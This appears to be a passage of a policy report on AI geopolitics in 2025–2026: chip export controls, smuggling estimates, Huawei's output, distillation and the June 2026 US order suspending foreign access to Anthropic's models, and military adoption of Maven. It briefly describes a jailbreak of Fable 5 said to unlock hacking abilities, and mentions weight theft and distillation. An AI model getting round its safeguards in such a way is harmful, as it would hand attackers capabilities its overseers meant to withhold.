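The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models through an order to a single company.

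The rules for China loosened and then tightened again in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The chip is more capable than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best. Among other conditions, sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

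Part of the delay came from Beijing, which issues its own import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, more compute than the Horinger site has, but most of the chips must stay outside mainland China.

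Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule, in effect since 19 November, that restricts advanced American chips outside China. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence to use these chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is American-owned. The commerce secretary had judged that chips sold in those countries were unusually likely to end up elsewhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences.

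### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the largest published estimate of smuggling. It concludes that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling may have been anything from a minor source of China's compute to its main one.

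Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in all. Two cases account for most of these. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and reporters could not trace about 50,000 chips that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each sells. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000.

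Other estimates are lower. CNAS (2025) cites reports of tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over two years. Their rough agreement with Epoch AI's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for counting sellers.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This route could account for over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

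### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million in 2026, and its chips are far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output will be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much compute. Huawei's output for the year will be smaller than the capacity of Colossus 2.

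Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI traces the 2026 chips by where their memory comes from:

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its old stockpile in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its compute output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

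China's processors are behind as well. Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, and Epoch AI considers it most competitive in this area. One of its systems joins 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack. Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips while they can get them.

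### Better algorithms

A developer short of chips can try to train an equally capable model with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year. Kaplan also credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Better training data can help too. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights, partly because its developers selected the training data more carefully.

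Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that gains in compute efficiency have two effects. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each model, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency rises sixfold a year for both. The table gives the amount each would have had to spend at the start to get the same model:

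| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| After one year | $6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| After two years | $36 billion | $3.6 billion |

After about 15 months, the follower can build the model the leader started with. By then the leader has a model that would have cost ten times as much at the start, and the follower stays 15 months behind as long as both budgets are constant. If the leader triples its budget every year while the follower's stays constant, the lag grows to 19 months after two years and 23 after three. If both triple their budgets every year, the lag shrinks to under ten months because both are advancing faster.

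So efficiency brings old capabilities within reach of more states without necessarily threatening the leader. This matters for safety because Pilz, Heim and Brown expect large investors to discover dangerous capabilities first, giving governments some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. The example assumes that both sides get each new algorithm at once. The lag is longer if the leader keeps its methods secret and shorter if the follower can copy its models.

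In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the gap disappears in the long run on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100, because both developers approach the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap lasts unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

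Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a cheap model succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and an expensive one at 99 per cent, and that these rates later rise to 99 and 99.99 per cent. The gap in success rates has fallen from nine percentage points to about one, but the cheap model now makes a hundred times as many errors as the expensive one, up from ten times as many. Under Fogelson and colleagues' assumptions, halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training compute.

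Which measure matters depends on the job. A translation office may not care about the last few errors, but they matter to an agent that must complete a thousand steps without a mistake. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two per cent in thirteen months as evidence that leads don't last, but a shrinking percentage cannot establish that. The proof is also limited, because it concerns the very long run and gives no dates.

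### Distillation

Distillation saves compute because a follower that trains on the leader's answers, which often include the reasoning steps, doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. It is hard to stop because the follower's questions can look like an ordinary customer's.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed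 the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The record fits the second view better. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 models from users, which made the models hard to copy, yet DeepSeek's R1 surpassed o1-mini within four months. Distillation also cannot put a follower ahead, because the follower has nothing to copy until the leader offers a model to customers.

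### Open weights, rented chips and theft

A state can skip training by using a model with open weights. Meta pioneered large open models, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. As a result, capability now spreads largely from China to the rest of the world, including America's allies. Woodward and Rogoyski consider open weights both more capable and more vulnerable to political pressure than people assume. Beijing could stop its companies publishing new models, and Washington could press allies not to use them, but neither could recall the copies already in circulation.

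Published weights greatly reduce the need for compute but do not remove it. Epoch AI assumes a cost of $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, so the ten or so needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost about $200,000, which a ministry could afford. Serving a whole country would take many more chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, though outsiders don't know how many they use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is mostly the capacity American cloud providers have left after serving American AI developers, so it shows what is possible more than what is likely. Even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, which excludes rented chips. Most such renting was legal until the November 2026 rule, which BIS (2026) says is meant to bring controls on remote access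 into line with those on shipping chips. The rule may also make rented compute an unreliable basis for a national AI programme, because the United States can cut it off.

The evidence on theft is thinner, since victims and thieves both have reasons to keep quiet. A very large model's weights are small compared with some past data thefts. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about a thirty-fifth of what Chinese hackers took from Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Such secrets could help a state build its own systems.

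### Longer lags or faster substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that China would be much closer to the frontier without them. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so such a sale would more than double its stock. The analysis also says that Huawei's production would still be less than half of Nvidia's even if it rose a hundredfold by 2027. That seems exaggerated, since by Epoch AI's estimate a rise of about thirteenfold would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, though even that is far beyond what Huawei can do soon.

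Critics reply that the controls have given China a protected market to develop its own chips in. James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia, because Chinese chips had already taken over. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food-delivery company, that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster with Huawei's newest chip. China can also power such sites. Yew and Wen (2026) describe in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* how its boom in power generation could help narrow the gap with the US.

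Supporters and critics of the controls both have good evidence, partly because they are talking about different things. Substitution has so far produced only a small quantity of weaker chips, many of which contain foreign memory, and the controls have evidently limited how much compute China has. Their effect on the lag between models is harder to find. Critics can point out that the lag shortened while the controls were in force. Supporters can answer that it might have vanished without them, though nobody can observe that alternative.

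The years after 2026 should give a better test of the controls. Chinese developers have trained on stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips as well as their own, and Huawei has relied on stockpiled memory. If the stockpiles run out and the new rule on rented compute works, a longer lag would be evidence that the controls are effective. If the lag still stays at about six months, better algorithms and distillation probably matter more than the number of chips.

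Export controls barely affect America's closest allies. France could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could pay for, but its best developer is further behind the frontier than the leading Chinese companies are. The controls therefore cannot be the main reason so few states build frontier models. Most governments and companies outside the United States and China have not spent enough to compete, and exempting them from the controls would not change that.

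## The June 2026 export order and allied access to frontier models

A country that relies on foreign companies for frontier models can use them only while those companies are willing to sell access and their government allows it. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from supplying its two newest models to foreigners unless it had a licence, and Fable 5, the one on general sale, was unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

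The episode is close to a natural experiment because an outside event suddenly cut off access, so observers can compare before with after. The comparison is crude, since Americans lost access too and the episode ended before anyone could have built a replacement. The most useful evidence for forecasting is the sequence in which different users regained access.

### From selected users to none

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so in April Anthropic gave it only to organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to help them repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of organisations at about 200, including the US government. European governments wanted the model for the same purpose, but at first only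 a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*).

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against hacking, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It had no quick way to sort customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including customers who used them through the big cloud platforms. Users lost the best models available, but Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors kept working.

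The order was a response to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Officials feared that it gave users access to the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. A White House official told Politico that the government had resorted to export controls "after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

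Britain asked over the weekend for an exemption from the restriction. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected to lift the restriction for everyone or no one.

The government lifted the controls for Americans first. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned that day or the next, depending on the source.

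### Why a letter could do this

Most American export rules are first published as drafts that companies can comment on. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and requires a licence for something the company could previously do without one. According to Just Security, the department had used these letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

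The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

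Applying these powers to a running model was new. A chip sold abroad crosses a border, but when a customer in London uses a rented model, text goes back and forth while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no code or technology. The 2025 diffusion framework would have controlled model weights but not the use of models. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bill suggests lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such access.

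The government could argue that letting someone use a model amounts to transferring it, since a rival can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules let an American company give a foreign colleague the machine-readable form of a program without treating it as a release of the controlled source code, even though a skilled engineer could work back to that code. By the same reasoning, access to a chatbot should not count as a controlled release just because a user could distil the model.

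Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government, that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. But the letter named the two models rather than particular answers, and it covered every foreigner, although the military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the case's urgency, but it could still use the same legal theory in another letter.

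### Who waited, and for how long

| Users | Model | Time without access |
|---|---|---|
| Some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco | Mythos Preview | None |
| More than 100 American institutions | Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| The general public, in the United States and abroad | Fable 5 | 18 days |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos | About three months |

For the first two weeks, a bank in Paris had no less access than a bank in Chicago. Nationality mattered much more when access came back. The second letter covered American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but no ally's power grid or hospital system.

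The EU had to wait until September, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An ally that had relied on open-weight models would have waited longer, since the projection described earlier has Chinese developers matching Mythos Preview only around March 2027. Waiting for permission was slow and humiliating, but still the quickest way for a state without its own frontier developer to get that level of capability.

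The models also came back with tighter limits. Anthropic blocked most uses of the Amazon technique and passed such requests to a weaker model. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic admitted the new filter might catch more harmless requests. These errors mostly affect defenders, who look for flaws and test repairs every day.

### Permission after the order

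Ten days before the letter, an executive order of 2 June had given the government another way to influence releases. It created a voluntary system in which developers show their most capable models to officials for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In practice, companies have found it hard to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

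Britain had already learned that an ally could lose some of its access to frontier models. In late September the White House, without an export letter, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, arguing that American officials should test American models first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October.

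As of December 2026, allied customers can again rent the models that American developers sell to the public, but the Mythos models are still available only to selected organisations. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that after the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration went ahead with a plan to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. No ally has a public guarantee that its access won't be cut off again.

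### What the allies did

Allied politicians reacted within hours. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting a model that "got switched off by a foreign government" (Euronews, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called the shutdown a defence problem, because armed forces now use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis, in which many institutions had been exposed to the same few risks.

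President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. At the G7 summit in Évian, he tried to negotiate restored access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about letting "trusted partners" in allied countries use the best models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that G7 countries could then have used the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Nine days later, the Americans applied the phrase "trusted partners" only to American institutions.

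NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Stanciuc reported beforehand that allies were demanding access to the most capable hacking models while building their own defence AI, and that the official programme would barely mention the subject. The allies argued about access mostly in private, as they had about access to the American target list during the Kosovo war.

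The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France had first obtained informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, he mainly asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and the Americans refused. In November, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the alliance's next stage was meeting opposition in Europe. The EU and Canada have meanwhile looked at bargaining together.

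### Budgets for sovereign AI

Politicians also called for sovereign AI, meaning models and machines under national control. Most of the money in the programmes that Woodward and Rogoyski survey predates the order, so it cannot measure the reaction:

| Programme | Money | What it buys | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Falcon models and a planned five-gigawatt campus | American chips, with conditions on ties to China |
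| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | Over $100 billion planned | 2,200 megawatts of data centres, Arabic models | American technology and rules |
| EU (InvestAI) | Target of €200 billion | Four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | The chips |
| Britain | £2 billion for public compute, £500 million for domestic firms, £1.1 billion for hardware | Twentyfold growth in public compute by 2030, including a £750 million supercomputer | Frontier models |

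These sums look much larger than the £500 million that Britain is investing in its own firms, but they are hard to compare because they combine private money, targets and old commitments. About 70 per cent of the projects tracked in CNAS's Sovereign AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that moves from an American model to a national data centre full of American chips can be hurt by export rules on chips instead of export rules on models.

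Britain's flagship machine, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A consortium is using Isambard-AI to train a British open-weight model due in late 2026, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is paying for the ability to run and test models. Official documents contain no promise of more than that.

### An overreaction that ended in 18 days

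Reiners thinks Europeans were wrong to fear deliberate coercion. In this account, officials reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other tool. Reiners argues that a government trying to coerce its allies would have found a method that did not shut down one of its own leading companies. The law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also rejects the idea of a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

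The events of June mostly support them. The order affected American customers just as much, and City AM reports that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models, not to single out Britain or Europe. Fortune (2026) suggests that the quarrel may have been with Anthropic itself, which Trump had called a radical left company and which the Pentagon had already dropped as a supplier. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them and their government a reason to maintain foreign customers' access.

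The September request is harder to explain this way because it singled out Britain's testing institute, involved several companies and followed no known jailbreak. The administration reversed it within weeks as well, which is some comfort. But two reversals in four months suggest that the government restricts first and negotiates later, which can harm users such as a hospital that loses a tool overnight, even if nobody intends it.

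### A reason to build or pool

Elly Rostoum of CEPA, the Washington think tank that also published Reiners' article, draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that the United States has shown it can use AI access as leverage, acting alone and with immediate worldwide effect, and that allies will remember. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue from history that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it, and that the possibility of losing GPS was enough to make Europe build Galileo, whereas access to AI has actually been cut off. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*) that the order undercut the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad.

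Galileo was still useful when it arrived two decades after GPS because a navigation signal does not go out of date. The AI frontier, however, moves every few months, so a European model that took even three years to reach today's standard would be well behind when it arrived. Mistral's slide since 2024 shows how quickly a capable developer can lose ground.

Money is less of an obstacle for Europe as a whole than for any single member. One of the planned EU sites could train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models within about five weeks, even if its 100,000 chips were no better than H100s. Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to an independent frontier model, and this is hard to dispute for a single middle power. A pooled European effort could probably pay for the final training run, but it would still lack the compute for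 years of experiments, experienced teams and, on present evidence, a single developer that all the governments would agree to back.

### The pull of Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are the quickest way for allies to stop depending on American permission. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who said that for some purposes they would be "an attractive back-up". They are also much cheaper to run. In an open letter against the order, about 80 security experts called Anthropic's models only a small advance on rivals such as the Chinese Kimi 2.7, which anyone could download. If they were right, allies that switched would have given up little capability.

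That may be true for general office work, but the British and American tests of Kimi K3 show otherwise for hacking and cyber defence, the use that caused the dispute. Leicht also doubted that fear of losing customers would restrain the Trump administration, because no other country comes close to the United States in data centres and chips. Relying on Chinese models would also mean relying on Beijing to keep allowing new ones.

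The United States might also restrict Chinese open-weight models. After reports in July that it was considering limits, 179 founders and companies protested in a letter, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others protested in a joint statement. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. The August framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but the administration could still deal with them separately. The 18-day interruption was probably too short to make many organisations switch, but a second one might.

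### What a middle power can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski price the forms of control open to a state without a frontier developer. Arranged from plain renting to full independence, they look like this:

| Form of control | Indicative cost | Effect of another order like June's |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a foreign model | Usage fees | Access stops at once |
| Renting with a guarantee between governments | Mainly diplomatic concessions | Depends on whether the supplier's government keeps its word |
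| Adapting open-weight models to national languages and tasks | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | None, if the country also has machines to run them |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | None |
| Running models on domestic machines for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | None, though the models may be weaker |
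| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model in 2026, perhaps $1–3 billion by late 2027, plus a cluster at $3–5 billion | None for the model, but the chips are still foreign |

The costs are order-of-magnitude estimates, partly from consultancies and trade websites, but the jump before the last row is too large for better estimates to remove. For roughly the price of a few fighter aircraft, a country can make sure that a withdrawal of access leaves it with weaker AI instead of none. For most states this is the best value on the list. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first, does not need a frontier model.

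Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators, though about ten would be just enough to hold its weights. At Epoch AI's price for Huawei's newest chip, a 64-chip system would cost about $1.3 million before networking, power and staff. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a website that distributes them can disappear as easily as a rented service. They also advise governments to rehearse switching from the rented model to the local one. In June 2026, the US government gave its own national-security agencies similar advice, telling them to use several suppliers and keep control of their systems.

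The advice to use two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, is less practical for an ally, because a NATO defence ministry is unlikely to send its work to a server in China. Its realistic option is to rent an American model for the hardest tasks and run a model locally for work that cannot be interrupted.

The weak point is cyber defence, where the difference between the best model and the second best may decide whether defenders find a flaw before attackers do. An ally therefore needs access to frontier models, which money alone will not buy. Woodward and Rogoyski propose agreements like those governments make on energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such a deal can require concessions, as when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology.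 Europe's strongest bargaining asset is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. So far Europe has used that leverage to protect ASML's freedom to sell, and has not obtained a promise of access to models.

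## How armed forces have taken up AI

An armed force's gains from a frontier model should depend more on its organisational capital (its ability to change its people, training and ways of fighting) than on money or chips. The United States, NATO, Ukraine and China have all used AI for military purposes or tried to, but the evidence is much better for the United States and NATO.

### The Maven Smart System

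The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Satellites pose the same problem on a larger scale. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine one day of the company's images. Google was an early partner in Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American company that specialises in combining data from many sources, took over.

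Palantir's Maven Smart System covers every step of the kill chain. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and a person checks them. The software then ranks the aircraft or guns that could attack a target, based on time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, sends the order and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that gathering the data took 97 per cent of analysts' time.

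Maven took several years to become useful. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Officers and programmers then developed it together, and by 2022 the corps relied on it for targeting. In 2024, CSET and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory reported that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

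The corps achieved this result in exercises, where no real enemy was trying to deceive the sensors. It was also directing artillery and missiles, which takes less planning than an air campaign. The 2003 staff had older computers, so some of the saving probably comes from ordinary software rather than AI. Even with these caveats, a tenth of the reported gain would be large.

Maven spread quickly once it worked. The Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract in 2024. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million because it expected many more users, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS estimates about 80,000 in 2026, relying on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. By early 2026 every American combatant command had the system. In a March memo, the deputy defence secretary made it a "program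 of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. The average pace over the whole campaign is more informative, because planners can choose fixed targets for the first day long in advance. The campaign's roughly 13,000 targets came to about 340 a day, so staffs had to keep checking damage and drawing up new lists for more than five weeks. White House figures in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* include 2,000 command centres, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

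These numbers don't tell us how often the strikes hit the right target or whether they helped to win the war, which Iran's government survived. Faster targeting can also leave other parts of an operation unable to keep up. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect artillery units that use Maven to run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too.

General-purpose models entered Maven through Anthropic, whose Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced the arrangement in November 2024, and the Pentagon expanded its own contract with Anthropic in July 2025. Analysts can ask a language model questions in ordinary English, have it find patterns in thousands of detections, or have it draft possible plans. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from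 image recognition. That estimate is much weaker evidence than the exercises.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the official in charge of Pentagon research, said that he could not simply turn on other models, because each one takes a lot of work to fit into classified systems. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. An ally with one foreign supplier should expect more trouble changing models than the Pentagon, which has several frontier developers at home.

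### NATO and its members

NATO bought Maven faster than its members had bought almost any of the capabilities they lacked in the Kosovo war. The purchase came on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO first set out what it needed, according to a statement by the alliance's communications agency (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and received clearance for the alliance's classified network (NATO, 2026).

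These dates come from the buyer, and "technical" capability means that the system works, not that headquarters make better decisions. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who runs NATO's eight-person Maven team, gave more modest figures in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. In less than a year, the team had connected 15 existing systems and users had built fewer than 50 applications. Adoption by NATO's command also does not mean adoption by its 32 members' national forces, although a NATO representative told Janes, a defence publisher, that nine members were already using Maven in 2025.

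NATO's version of Palantir's software can run different models, including those of France's Mistral. An export order against one American model, like the one in June 2026, would therefore not disable it, though an order against Palantir's software might.

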